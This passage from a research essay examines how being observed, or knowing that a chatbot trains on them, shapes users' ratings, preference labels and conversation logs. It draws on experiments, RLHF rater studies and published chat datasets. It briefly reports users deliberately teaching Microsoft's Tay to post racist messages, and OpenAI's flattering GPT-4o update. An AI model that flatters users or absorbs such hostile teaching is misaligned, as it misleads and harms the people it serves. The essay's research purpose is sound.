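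The researchers also asked participants whether they ever tried to "talk" to the algorithms they used in daily life or hide things from them. Around 47% described clearly strategic behaviour, 28% did not, and the other answers were ambiguous. The 47% is a rough estimate, because the question suggested examples of such behaviour and the researchers classified the answers with ChatGPT in ten separate sessions, whose results varied widely.

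The answers show that strategic ratings can be too high or too low. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they loved the band and wanted more punk. Another sometimes withheld a thumbs-up from a song they liked because they didn't want a feed full of similar artists. A company therefore can't correct for strategic users by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

### How far this carries over to chatbots

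None of these experiments involved a chatbot. Treiman and colleagues note that people accept unfair offers more often when more money is at stake, so participants who gave up 15 cents might have behaved differently if each rejection had cost them $50. The small stakes hardly weaken the comparison with ratings, because a user loses no money by clicking a thumbs-down. They matter more for what users write in a conversation, because a user who rewrites a question to set a good example may get a less useful answer. People are therefore probably more willing to teach through ratings than through their questions.

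The ultimatum game has an unusually clear standard of fairness, and nearly everyone who tries to teach an AI to play it pushes the AI toward that standard. Chatbot users want different things. Some may mark down a gentle reply to get blunter ones, while others do the reverse, and in a large dataset some of these efforts will cancel out. Feedback is more likely to shift consistently where most people agree on how an AI should behave, for example that it should be polite or should not encourage cruelty. Users might then downvote a cruel joke even though it made them laugh.

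Whether acting differently to teach a model counts as an error depends on what the company wants to learn. In an example from Treiman, reported by GovTech, people drive especially carefully because they are training a self-driving car. In a city like St. Louis, where drivers often go through short yellow lights, a car that had learned only perfect driving might be more dangerous. Deliberate teaching can similarly mislead a chatbot company that wants to know what people ordinarily enjoy. But if the company wants to know which replies people think a chatbot should give, ratings meant to teach it may be more useful than spontaneous reactions.

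A chatbot user also has very little influence on a model that learns from millions of people. *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) used their dictator game to test how people behave when they supply only a small share of the training data. People whose choices were the algorithm's only training data took the selfish option 70% of the time, compared with 79% for those who supplied 1% of the data alongside 99 earlier participants.

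Sharing the training with one other person had a similar effect, raising the figure to 77%. People who trained the algorithm alone chose selfishly 71% of the time when it decided for strangers, although its decision did not affect their own payment. Klockmann and colleagues therefore attribute the difference to a weaker sense of responsibility, not to money. Each group had only about 30 people making decisions, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

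A single user supplies far less than 1% of a large chatbot's training data. Users who realise this may not bother to set a good example, so their conversations and ratings may be closer to their ordinary behaviour than the ultimatum experiments suggest. But since most of the change appeared when just two people shared the training, going from a hundred contributors to millions may make little further difference. All the participants in this experiment knew they were training an algorithm, so it can't show how selfishly they would have behaved if they hadn't known.

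Some users will want to contribute to training, like the five people who told Kwesi and colleagues that they hoped their conversations would improve the technology for others. Knowing that the chatbot might learn from them gave these people a reason to be open, and their openness could offset some of the self-censorship that the same knowledge causes in other users.

Memory features give users a more selfish reason to teach the chatbot, and much more influence over it. A user may be one of millions who shape the next version of the model, but they supply nearly all the information the chatbot remembers about them. They can also see the result in their next conversation, whereas a rating may not affect a model for months, if at all. The music trial is a better guide to this kind of teaching than the ultimatum game, because participants in the trial expected personal recommendations within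 minutes. If the provider also trains a general model on those conversations, instructions that one person meant only for their own chatbot may influence everyone else's.

### Hostile teaching and Microsoft's Tay

People can also teach a model things its developer doesn't want. In 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Users deliberately taught it to post racist, sexist and anti-Semitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* examines a different way of influencing what models learn, in which creators withdraw their work from training sets.

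Tay was unusually easy to manipulate because it learned quickly and replied in public, so the people teaching it could see within hours that it was working and encourage others to join in. They would have much less influence on a model whose developer filters and prunes chat logs before training, as Meta does, because thousands of nearly identical insults would contribute little. It would be harder to detect people who asked ordinary, varied questions and then rated the answers dishonestly.

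## Ratings and preference labels given under observation

People may rate a chatbot's reply differently if they expect someone to see the rating, though most of them aren't trying to teach the chatbot anything.

A paid rater might be asked to compare two replies to a woman whose brother gambles and wants a third loan, having repaid neither of the first two. One reply tells her to refuse because he will probably lose the money. The other gives the arguments on each side and suggests that she and her brother see a debt adviser together. The rater might give a friend the first answer but choose the second at work because it is easier to defend to a supervisor. If the guidelines penalised evasive answers, the same worry would make the rater more likely to choose the first.

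The woman herself has no guidelines or supervisor. Research on social-desirability bias suggests that if she pictures someone reading her choice, she may pick the reply that makes her look like a patient sister. Otherwise she will probably choose whichever reply helped or comforted her. Observation should therefore push paid raters towards what their employer seems to want and ordinary users, more weakly, towards what looks respectable.

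### How companies check paid raters

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI chose raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers compared applicants' judgements with their own and tended to reject people who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. They also scored applicants' written replies to sensitive prompts. The raters they hired followed written instructions and asked the researchers about hard cases in a shared chat room. The researchers acknowledged that they were "aligning to our preferences".

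A rater may agree with the researchers because the researchers recruited someone who thinks as they do, or because the rater has learned what the researchers want to see. Only the second is an observation effect, but both produce the same labels.

Companies keep checking raters' work after hiring them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) lists the usual methods, including test questions with known answers, scores for agreement between raters, and contracts that compare raters with one another. Raters who fail a check can lose pay. In *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025), 40 outside annotators wrote conversations and earned money only for those the client accepted, while seven in-house annotators earned an hourly wage. For *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), researchers reviewed crowd workers'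 labels by hand and rejected 49.2% of them, often because the worker had given no meaningful explanation. Neither of these last two projects collected preference labels, but preference raters who work on similar terms have the same reason to consider what a reviewer will accept.

The usual case for such checks is that people get tired and cut corners. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a rater who considers some comparisons carefully and guesses on the rest. If $\eta$ is the share the rater considers carefully, and $p$ is the chance that a careful rater prefers reply $A$, the label favours $A$ with probability

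$$P(A) = \eta\,p + \frac{1-\eta}{2}.$$

If careful raters prefer reply $A$ 80% of the time and half the labels are random guesses, $A$ will be preferred in about 65% of the labels. Guessing makes the preference look weaker but leaves the same reply ahead. Observation can change how often careful raters prefer $A$, and if that rate falls far enough below 50%, the other reply comes out ahead.

Liu and colleagues compare two ways of estimating how carefully a rater works. A company can check the rater's labels against an expert's, or it can test whether the rater gives the same answer to the same question twice. They find that the second method can work better, because raters may disagree with an expert for good reasons. The second method also gives raters less incentive to imitate the expert. However, a rater could pass the repeat test by following a simple rule, such as always choosing the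 more cautious reply.

### Ordinary users' clicks

Users know what they wanted from a question better than any contractor does, but nobody makes them choose carefully between two replies. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that a company can't slip test questions into people's own conversations or require them to answer twice. They propose generating one reply with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's reply more often, while careless users should choose each about half the time. The company can then train only on the attentive users' choices.

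Such a filter could misclassify an observation effect as carelessness. Suppose the stronger model is also blunter, and attentive users normally choose it 70% of the time. Users who avoid blunt replies because they imagine someone will read their ratings might choose the stronger model only half the time, so the filter would discard their labels. If the stronger model were the more cautious one, the filter would keep those users and rate them as especially attentive.

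The best recent evidence on whether an audience affects one-click ratings comes from the social network X, which in June 2024 hid who liked a post from everyone except the likers and the post's author. In *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content*, Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) analysed 153,704 posts from eight weeks before the change to four weeks after it. If embarrassment had held people back, likes for politicians, extremists and OnlyFans performers should have risen compared with likes for singers, actors and gamers.

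Chuai and colleagues found no detectable rise in likes on the risky accounts, and those likes did not increase relative to reposts, which remained public. They also surveyed 203 X users. Some, especially those with more education and income, said they would be slightly more willing to like risky posts in private, but the group's average willingness did not change significantly.

Hiding names from strangers thus seems to have made little difference to what people liked. However, the person who wrote a post could still see who had liked it, and so could X. Chatbot ratings have no public audience, so users who worry about someone seeing them probably worry about the company that runs the chatbot. X's change did not remove the equivalent observer, which was X itself.

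Comparing users' behaviour with paid experts' opinions doesn't isolate the effect of being observed. Before OpenAI released its flattering GPT‑4o update in April 2025, it tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, and later said that was the wrong decision. The testers knew that colleagues would read their opinions, but they also had far more experience of judging models than the users did and were looking for different things.

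### When accountability improves judgement

Checking raters may improve their judgement as well as distort it. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, found both effects when they asked 325 people for their views on four political issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. The researchers told one group that its answers were confidential and untraceable, and that researchers at another institution would analyse them. The other groups signed their names and expected to justify their views to another participant in a taped discussion. One of these groups was told that this person was liberal, another that the person was conservative, and another nothing about the person's politics.

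Among people who wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, those expecting a liberal partner averaged about 5.5 on a seven-point scale, where higher scores were more liberal, compared with 4.8 for the anonymous group. Those expecting a conservative partner averaged about 4.4. People who didn't know their partner's politics hardly changed their opinions, but they thought about the issues in more depth. On a scale from 1 to 7, coders rated the complexity of their notes at 2.05 on average, compared with 1.56 for the anonymous group.

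When people stated their position first, the audience had no significant effect on their opinions. Those who expected a discussion wrote simpler thoughts than the anonymous group, mostly defending what they had already said.

A paid rater with detailed guidelines is like someone who has to justify their views to a person whose politics they know. The comparison is imperfect because raters rarely have to defend a choice face to face, and following guidelines is part of their job. But it suggests that telling raters exactly what a reviewer wants could make them conform, while telling them only that someone will review their reasoning could make them think harder.

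Asking raters for reasons may help, and *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) cites earlier research in which written justifications improved label quality. Tetlock and colleagues' results imply that the effect depends on when raters write their reasons. Raters who write them before choosing may think more carefully or shift towards the reviewer's view, while those who write them afterwards may simply defend their choice.

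In a 2017 interview with Government Executive, Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. He thought accountability helped when people respected their audience, didn't know its views, and felt no pressure to justify what they had already said or done. In *Do the Right Thing*, a simulation of a meeting with advertising agency staff, accountability sometimes led staff to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information.

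More encouraging results come from a ten-month tournament in which people predicted political events. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, measured errors with the Brier score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). The combined forecasts of people held accountable for their accuracy scored 0.28, compared with 0.41 for people not held accountable at all. Chang and colleagues warn that the groups were poorly matched. The accountable group had also received training and feedback, although a separate comparison suggested that the training made little difference.

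Another comparison in the tournament did use random assignment. People accountable for accuracy scored 0.28, which was better than the 0.33 scored by those accountable for following good forecasting methods. But forecasters eventually learn whether the event happened, while nobody can look up whether the woman should have received the blunt reply about her brother. Checking raters against the truth should make labels more accurate for factual or mathematical answers. For advice and tone, the company can check only whether raters follow its guidelines, agree with someone else or give the same label again, and raters may put the extra effort into predicting the reviewer's judgment.

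### When raters disagree with themselves

Some labels may not express a preference, whether or not anyone is watching. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, arrange raters' responses along a spectrum. It runs from "non-attitudes", which are answers from people who have no opinion but must give one, to genuine preferences, which stay fairly stable. The middle of the spectrum consists of preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever seems important. Errors caused by the task, for example by a confusing question, form a separate category.

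Four tests of consistency have been proposed for raters' preferences. A rater with a genuine preference should give similar answers on different days, to reworded questions with the same meaning, to the same options in a different order, and to different questions about the same value. Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first two tests to existing data.

The test over time used PRISM, a dataset in which some people had rated the same reply to the same prompt more than once. The researchers found 44 cases where a person's scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, and sorted these cases by likely reason.

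| Likely reason | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 | One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Error caused by the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good scored 63 and 85 |

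The researchers classified only cases in which people had contradicted themselves, so the 25 cases don't show that most ratings in PRISM lack an opinion behind them.

An analysis of PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, tested the effect of wording. When two prompts meant the same thing, 16.7% of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded version. The analysis covered only seven pairs of prompts, three of them equivalent in meaning, so the percentage may not hold for other material.

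The inconsistencies did not cancel out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters from small samples like those common in RLHF, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. They have not tested whether removing such raters produces a better model.

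The scale may explain part of the pattern. Someone who scores nearly everything between 90 and 100 has little room to differ from their own scores by 15 points, so people who rate most things as very harmful will tend to look consistent. Carelessness could also contribute, although Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies remained among people who passed attention checks.

The study shows that many labels are unstable, but it does not isolate observation as the cause because it did not vary whether raters felt watched. Consistency tests would also miss a constant effect of observation, since a rater who always chose the reply a supervisor would approve of could pass all four. Filtering out inconsistent raters might then leave a larger share of labels from people who consistently hide what they think.

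### Strain as another source of bias

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters' working conditions could shift their choices. They propose that people under prolonged stress may come to prefer replies that comfort the user at once, validate their feelings without reservation and delay practical advice. If a fraction $f$ of labels come from strained raters, and strain changes the chance of choosing the comforting reply by $\delta$, the overall chance becomes

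$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta,$$

where $p_0$ is the chance without strain. If $f$ is 20% and $\delta$ is 15 percentage points, the comforting reply gains three points. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't remove this shift, and a reward model can learn it. Nor would agreement scores necessarily reveal it, because raters who share the same stressful conditions may agree with one another.

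These numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer five predictions and a plan for auditing models, but no results. They predict, for example, that raters' preference for validating replies grows with their exposure to distressing material, but testing this would require companies' private records. The planned pilot would give 200 prompts to three versions of an openly available model and measure how comforting the replies were. It would test whether the measurements work, but could not show that strain on raters had caused any difference. Most evidence of such strain comes from content moderators, who review violent or abusive material, and much less from people who compare chatbot replies.

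Their framework concerns strain, but the same formula applies to observation. If a company monitors all its paid raters, $f$ is 1, so any shift appears in full in the labels, and there are no unmonitored labels to compare them with.

### An experiment that would isolate observation

No published experiment appears to vary only whether people are observed while they compare chatbot replies. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) reports a partly similar experiment, in which participants wrote captions that they expected either ChatGPT or a person to judge. They pasted text into 20.1% of the captions when they expected ChatGPT to judge and 10.4% when they expected a person. The researchers treated pasting as a sign of outside help. The result suggests that people work differently when they expect a machine to judge their work, but participants were writing captions, not comparing replies, and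 all of them expected their work to be evaluated.

A suitable experiment would randomly assign raters to groups and give every group the same pairs of replies. One group would rate anonymously, with a procedure that assured them of their anonymity as convincingly as Tetlock and colleagues' did. Another would rate under their own names, knowing that the company stored their choices but that nobody would review them. A third would expect a supervisor to read each choice. All three would have the same guidelines and guaranteed pay, so that fear of losing money could not explain a difference. Further groups could be told what the supervisor preferred, which would help to separate conformity from greater care.

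Some pairs would need to match a candid reply with a cautious one of similar quality, and others would need to include a plainly wrong reply. Without the plainly wrong replies, changes in care and in preference could cancel out unnoticed. Suppose anonymous raters would choose the candid reply 70% of the time if they were careful, but they guess on half their comparisons. By Liu and colleagues' formula, they would choose it 60% of the time. Supervised raters might never guess but still choose the candid reply only 60% of the time because they worry about the supervisor. The two groups would look identical even though supervision had changed both their effort and their preferences. The pairs with a plainly wrong reply would reveal the difference in effort.

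The experiment would also have to be large. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in how often raters choose the candid reply, it would need nearly 400 independent judgements per group. Detecting a three-point change from 50% would take more than 4,000 per group. Judgements by the same rater are not independent, so the researchers would need even more if each person rated many pairs.

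A chatbot provider could run a similar test on ordinary users by varying a sentence beside its rating buttons. One group would read that staff may see their rating, a second would read that only software will process it, and a third would see the usual screen. Both statements would have to be true, so the provider would need to handle the first two groups' ratings differently. It would also have to count how many people stopped rating, because the average could change simply because different people chose to rate.

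## Whose conversations are collected, and what published chat logs show

As with ratings, an average across conversations can change because people behave differently or because different people end up in the sample. Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT for a soup recipe in her ordinary account, then opens a temporary chat to ask about bleeding in early pregnancy. She writes candidly in both, but the provider can train only on the first. She chose the temporary chat because of who she thought might read her question, so awareness of observers can distort a dataset even when it doesn't change what people write.

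### How much the missing conversations could matter

Let $q$ be the share of all conversations that a dataset leaves out. If a topic makes up a share $s_k$ of the conversations the dataset keeps and $s_m$ of those it misses, the topic's true share is

$$s = (1-q)\,s_k + q\,s_m,$$

and the dataset understates it by $q\,(s_m - s_k)$. Suppose, as an illustration, that 10% of conversations are missing, and that debt comes up in 2% of the others but 6% of the missing ones. The true share is 2.4%, so the dataset makes debt look a sixth rarer than it is. If people discussed the same things in the missing conversations as in the rest, the error would be zero however many were missing.

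None of the large providers appears to publish the share of users who opt out of training, so outsiders can't measure $q$. Indirect evidence suggests that most users don't opt out. About half of the American adults in DuckDuckGo's survey didn't know, or weren't sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default, and these people are unlikely to look for the setting. When Treiman and colleagues asked participants directly in *Opting In?*, most agreed to training, though they were sharing choices in a game rather than sensitive information such as their medical history.

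For the same number of missing conversations, temporary chats should distort topic shares more than opt-outs do. Opting out usually covers a whole account, so someone who opts out before discussing his divorce also removes every recipe and spreadsheet formula he asks for afterwards. This brings the missing conversations closer to the average. A temporary chat removes only the conversation he wanted to hide. Deleted chats probably resemble temporary ones, except that people also delete chats just to tidy up.

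OpenAI doesn't train on conversations from business accounts unless the organisation opts in, which customers of its programming interface can do by sending feedback. The excluded conversations are likely to contain more contracts and code than the rest, so the training data probably underrepresents that kind of work, whatever employees think about being observed.

People can also take a question to another company's chatbot. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) reports a British survey in which 36% of a representative sample used chatbots at least weekly. Of the regular users who were then questioned further, fewer than 5% relied on a single chatbot. Most users could therefore keep work questions in one company's logs and health questions in another's. Each company would see only some of the person's interests and would not know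 that others were missing.

Chat logs contain little or nothing from people who rarely or never use chatbots. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) analysed a major chatbot's logs but kept only people with at least five separate interactions, which left out the large fraction who tried it a few times. Some of them may have stopped because they distrusted the company, but many probably just didn't find it useful. Asking non-users what they would have typed doesn't solve the problem. In pilot sessions for *Attention to Non-Adopters* (2025), researchers found that non-users struggle to imagine what they would use a chatbot for.

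### Photographers whose pictures became training data

No comparable study has followed chatbot users after they learned that their conversations were training a model, so the nearest evidence comes from photographers. In 2020 Unsplash, a website where people share photographs for free use, released 25,000 of its images as a dataset for training AI. In *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*, Christian Peukert and colleagues compared photographers whose work was in the dataset with those whose work was not. The two groups had behaved similarly before the release, which makes it more likely that the release caused the later differences.

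Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, a summary of the research from 2026, reports that new uploads fell by around 40% relative to the comparison group. Affected photographers were also more likely to leave Unsplash, and those who stayed contributed far less than before. If chatbot users behave similarly, counting opt-outs and closed accounts would miss the people who stay but share less.

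Professionals reacted more strongly than casual contributors, as did people with more images in the dataset. The fall grew steeper after August 2022, when image generators such as Stable Diffusion became widely available. The photographs had been in the dataset for two years by then, so the steeper fall probably came from what photographers had learned about AI.

The effect on variety was much smaller. Esade reports that after three years new images were about 4% less varied and 2.5% more repetitive than they would have been without the release. The mix of contributors also changed, which may explain part of the loss. A dataset can apparently lose many contributions from the people affected and still cover most of the same subjects if others supply similar material. If cautious users held back, a chatbot's logs would still cover recipes and cover letters, but would lose material on subjects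 that only those users raise.

The researchers did not ask the photographers for their reasons, but two findings suggest that the photographers were deliberately responding to AI training. Affected photographers were three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a paid service that forbids training on its images. They also did not post more on Instagram, which they might have done if they had simply tired of Unsplash.

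The uploaders were probably protecting their income more than their privacy, since anyone could already see their pictures. They also gave up little by uploading less. A chatbot user who stops asking questions loses the answers, so a 40% fall in chatbot use would be surprising. A user who wants to withhold conversations from training loses much less by changing a setting, if they know it exists.

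### What people knew when they wrote

Outside researchers can't see providers' private logs, so they mostly rely on a few public or donated collections. These differ in what people knew while they were typing.

| Collection | Source of the conversations | What users knew while writing |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | A free chatbot run by a third party | They had agreed to the collection and release of their chats |
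| LMSYS-Chat-1M | A public website for trying out and comparing models | They had accepted terms that allowed the release of their chats |
| ShareGPT | Chats that ChatGPT users chose to share through a browser extension | Nothing about the dataset, unless they already planned to share |
| InVivoGPT | Past ChatGPT conversations that 300 people requested and donated | That the provider stored their chats, but not that researchers would ask for them |

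WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are the most exposed to an observation effect because their users consented before chatting. Someone who wanted advice about an affair could read the notice and go elsewhere, or stay and leave out the names. But users may accept a notice and then forget it, and people evidently typed very private things into these services. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* cites work on public chat logs by Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues, who published *Trust No Bot* in 2024. The logs contained users' email addresses, health conditions, passport numbers and locations.

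Publishing a passport number could hurt its owner, and few questions need one for a good answer. The reasoning that leads people to leave a hospital's name out of a question about drinking should make a passport number one of the first details they remove. The passport numbers in published chat logs suggest that some users had forgotten the notice, never took it in, or pasted a whole document without checking it. The logs don't show how many others removed their passport numbers first, because there is no record of what users left out.

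ShareGPT users chose what to share after seeing the whole conversation, but this collection too contained social security numbers and other identifying details. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* reports that ShareGPT's owners withdrew it for that reason. People are evidently poor at checking what they have written, even when they decide to share it. In August 2025, researchers discovered that Google was indexing ChatGPT conversations that users had inadvertently made public, some of which contained medical records and employment histories.

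ShareGPT has a different weakness as evidence of ordinary use. People chose which conversations to share through a browser extension, and they tend to share ones that were funny, impressive or alarming rather than routine requests such as converting ounces to grams. The collection therefore overrepresents memorable chats. It also contains isolated exchanges, so researchers can't follow one person over time.

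### Why donation after the fact helps

*Bowling with ChatGPT* describes InVivoGPT, a collection of donated chats. The donors wrote most of their messages before they heard of the study, so it can't have influenced those messages. They could still have been cautious because OpenAI was keeping the chats, or because a partner could read them on the laptop.

Donation also brings in some conversations that other sources lack. Opting out of training doesn't remove a chat from the user's own history, so users can donate chats that OpenAI may not train on. But donors can delete some chats first.

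The larger problem is which users agree to share their chats. *Bowling with ChatGPT* paid people $5 for their conversations and smaller sums for a survey and other files. Of the 300 donors, 61% were men and only four were 65 or older. The sample leaves out people who would never sell their chat history for $5, and they are probably also the most careful about what they type. Donated histories may therefore make users look more open than they are.

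Other donation studies recruit in much the same way. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), and about two-thirds of the donors were men. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) uses the same donors and describes them as a convenience sample from a crowdsourcing platform, willing to share their histories for money. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) required participants to use ChatGPT more than two or three times a month and to have completed more than ten online studies, so they were used to giving researchers information about themselves.

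Academic researchers may find it hard to reassure users who are wary of sharing their chats. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* reports a survey experiment in which 300 American users judged hypothetical scenarios where someone obtained their chats. They found sharing with a university researcher no more appropriate than sharing with an insurance company or a large technology firm. Consent and the removal of identifying details did affect their judgments.

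One study offers a partial check on whether people who agree to share their data differ from those who refuse. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, asked 767 people who had already donated their ChatGPT histories to also share records of the online studies they had completed. Only 425 agreed. Those who refused had used ChatGPT about as much per day as those who agreed, which is mildly reassuring, but the two groups may still have discussed different subjects with it. Both groups had also agreed to the first request, so the comparison doesn't cover people who would have refused from the start.

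### Health, loneliness and personal details over three years

The donated conversations in *Bowling with ChatGPT* run from December 2022 to January 2026. Health was the most common topic, at 10.1% of conversations, followed by finance at 9.4%, roleplay at 6.4% and mental health at 5.7%. The share of conversations about health was a third higher with GPT‑4o than with its predecessor, GPT‑3.5, and the share about mental health was 19% higher. Roleplay's share nearly tripled, while the shares for programming and job searches each fell by about half.

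These figures are shares, so some topics had to rise when others fell. If programmers moved their work to specialised coding tools, health's share would rise even if nobody asked more questions about it. GPT‑4o also added voice conversations, which people used for company more often than text. The model and its features changed as time passed, and the figures can't show how much each of these three factors contributed.

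Donors also disclosed more personal data over time. In the early months, 60–70% of them disclosed something personal. After GPT‑4o arrived, more than 90% did, and each person revealed a wider range of details. Overall, personal data appeared in 35% of conversations and 22% of exchanges, where an exchange is one message and its reply. It appeared in over half of conversations about mental health, but also in over half of those about job searches and drafting emails, where the task itself requires a name or a work history.

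*Bowling with ChatGPT* interprets this as a possible sign of deepening trust. Heavier use could produce much the same rise. If each exchange has a 22% chance of containing personal data, the chance that a person discloses something at least once in $n$ exchanges is

$$1 - (1 - 0.22)^n,$$

which is 71% for five exchanges and 92% for ten. Doubling the number of exchanges would reproduce nearly the whole trend without anyone becoming more open. Real disclosures cluster in certain conversations, so the true curve would be flatter, but the direction is the same. People do write more as they get used to the service. In a sample of new accounts for OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), users sent 50% more messages a day after six months than when they signed up, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The share of exchanges that contain personal data, tracked month by month, would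 be a better measure of openness than the share of people who ever disclose.

Deletion could also exaggerate the trend. Users have had two more years to regret and delete a chat from 2023 than a recent one. If they gradually delete their most embarrassing conversations, the remaining chats will understate how common such conversations were in the early months. Temporary chats would have the opposite effect if people use them more as they learn about them, because recent secrets would be missing.

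GPT‑4o labelled the conversations, which adds some uncertainty. In a sample of 50, its judgements about personal data matched the human verdict 79% of the time, and the human checkers disagreed with one another fairly often. Such errors make the totals less reliable, but they would create a false trend only if they became more or less common over time.

Disclosure among these donors stayed high during 2025, even as news about courts and ChatGPT logs spread. Despite the doubts above, this is some evidence that the news didn't frighten a large share of committed users out of disclosing things, since that should have caused a visible fall. The donors can't represent people whom the news drove away, because anyone who deleted their account had no history left to donate.

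### What the providers publish

Providers can analyse far more conversations than any outside researcher, and they don't need to ask for volunteers. OpenAI's first large usage study, by Chatterji and colleagues, used 1.58 million messages, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. OpenAI now publishes a regular series, and the edition of 26 October 2026, *Signals individual data* (2026), covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026 on the free plan and the three paid plans for individuals. It excludes business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and OpenAI warns that it probably under-represents business and technical use.

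OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, a methods page for an earlier edition that ran to December 2025, lists further exclusions: under-18s, deleted conversations, banned or deactivated accounts, and everyone who had opted out of training. A user who opted out so that a model wouldn't learn from her therapy notes was therefore missing from the usage statistics too. Comparing those statistics with OpenAI's potential training data could not have revealed that such users were missing, because both left them out.

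Software strips identifying details from each message, separates the message from the account, and passes it to a language model that reads it and assigns it a category. The model also receives up to ten earlier messages for context, and the software cuts each message off at 5,000 characters. OpenAI then adds random noise to the totals, a technique called differential privacy, to prevent anyone from working out from the published figures whether a particular message was in the data.

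The exclusions matter more than the noise or the sampling. OpenAI samples 100,000 messages a month, which gives a margin of error of about 0.09 percentage points for a topic with a 2% share. In the earlier example, where people raised debt three times as often in the missing conversations, the exclusions caused an error of 0.4 points. Sampling ten million messages would nearly eliminate the sampling error but would not reduce the error from the exclusions.

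Two details of the method limit what the series can show about self-censorship. First, the initial release grouped health questions with tutoring and how-to advice, and conversations about relationships with greetings and games. The number of health questions could therefore fall sharply while the published category barely changed. Second, OpenAI checked its classifiers against human judgements of WildChat conversations, whose users had agreed beforehand to share them. If people describe an illness less directly in one setting than in the other, a classifier that does well on WildChat may do worse on ordinary ChatGPT messages. OpenAI's researchers could easily miss the difference because they don't read ordinary ChatGPT messages.

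Anthropic has changed how it produces its statistics more than OpenAI has. Its original system, Clio, groups similar conversations and describes each group. For its January 2026 report, Anthropic also had Claude answer a fixed set of questions about every conversation in the sample, such as whether it was for work, education or personal use. Fixed questions make it easier to compare one month with the next, but analysts only get answers to the questions they thought to ask.

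The June 2026 edition samples conversations every day, whereas earlier editions each sampled a single week. Anthropic (2026) found that personal use rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people ask more about medical problems and seek more emotional support. Conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A one-week sample taken in mid-April would therefore have overstated how often people usually ask about tax.

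Anthropic also linked usage data to a survey of about 9,700 users, connecting what people say with what they do more closely than most research has. The sample excludes anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period, and people chose whether to respond. Around 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American employees. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. This gap could arise even if everyone answered truthfully, because managers also use Claude to write emails and check figures.

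### When people's accounts differ from the logs

Surveys and chat logs differ on how people use chatbots. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* reports that 6% of users said they discussed sexual or erotic subjects with ChatGPT, 16% said they used it for art and design, and about 30% said they used it for programming. The paper notes that sexual roleplay, creative work and programming all appear substantially more often in studies of chat logs.

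Embarrassment could explain the first difference but is a poor explanation for the third, since few people are ashamed of writing code. A simpler reason is that surveys count people and logs usually count conversations. If six of 100 users have 50 erotic roleplay conversations each, and the other 94 have five conversations each about other things, a survey answered honestly would put roleplay at 6% of users, while a complete log would put it at 39% of conversations. Programming can be just as concentrated among a few users. The logs also came from different services and different people.

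Sehgal and colleagues provide a closer comparison because they studied one behaviour on one platform. They examined how often people on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, used AI to help them complete studies. When asked directly, 11.3% said they had ever done so. Among 408 weekly ChatGPT users whose chat histories the researchers could match to their Prolific records, 68.4% had done so at least once.

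Some of the gap comes from comparing weekly ChatGPT users, who made up about 63% of the people surveyed, with everyone. But even if every person who admitted using AI was a weekly user, only 18% of weekly users would have admitted it, still far below 68%.

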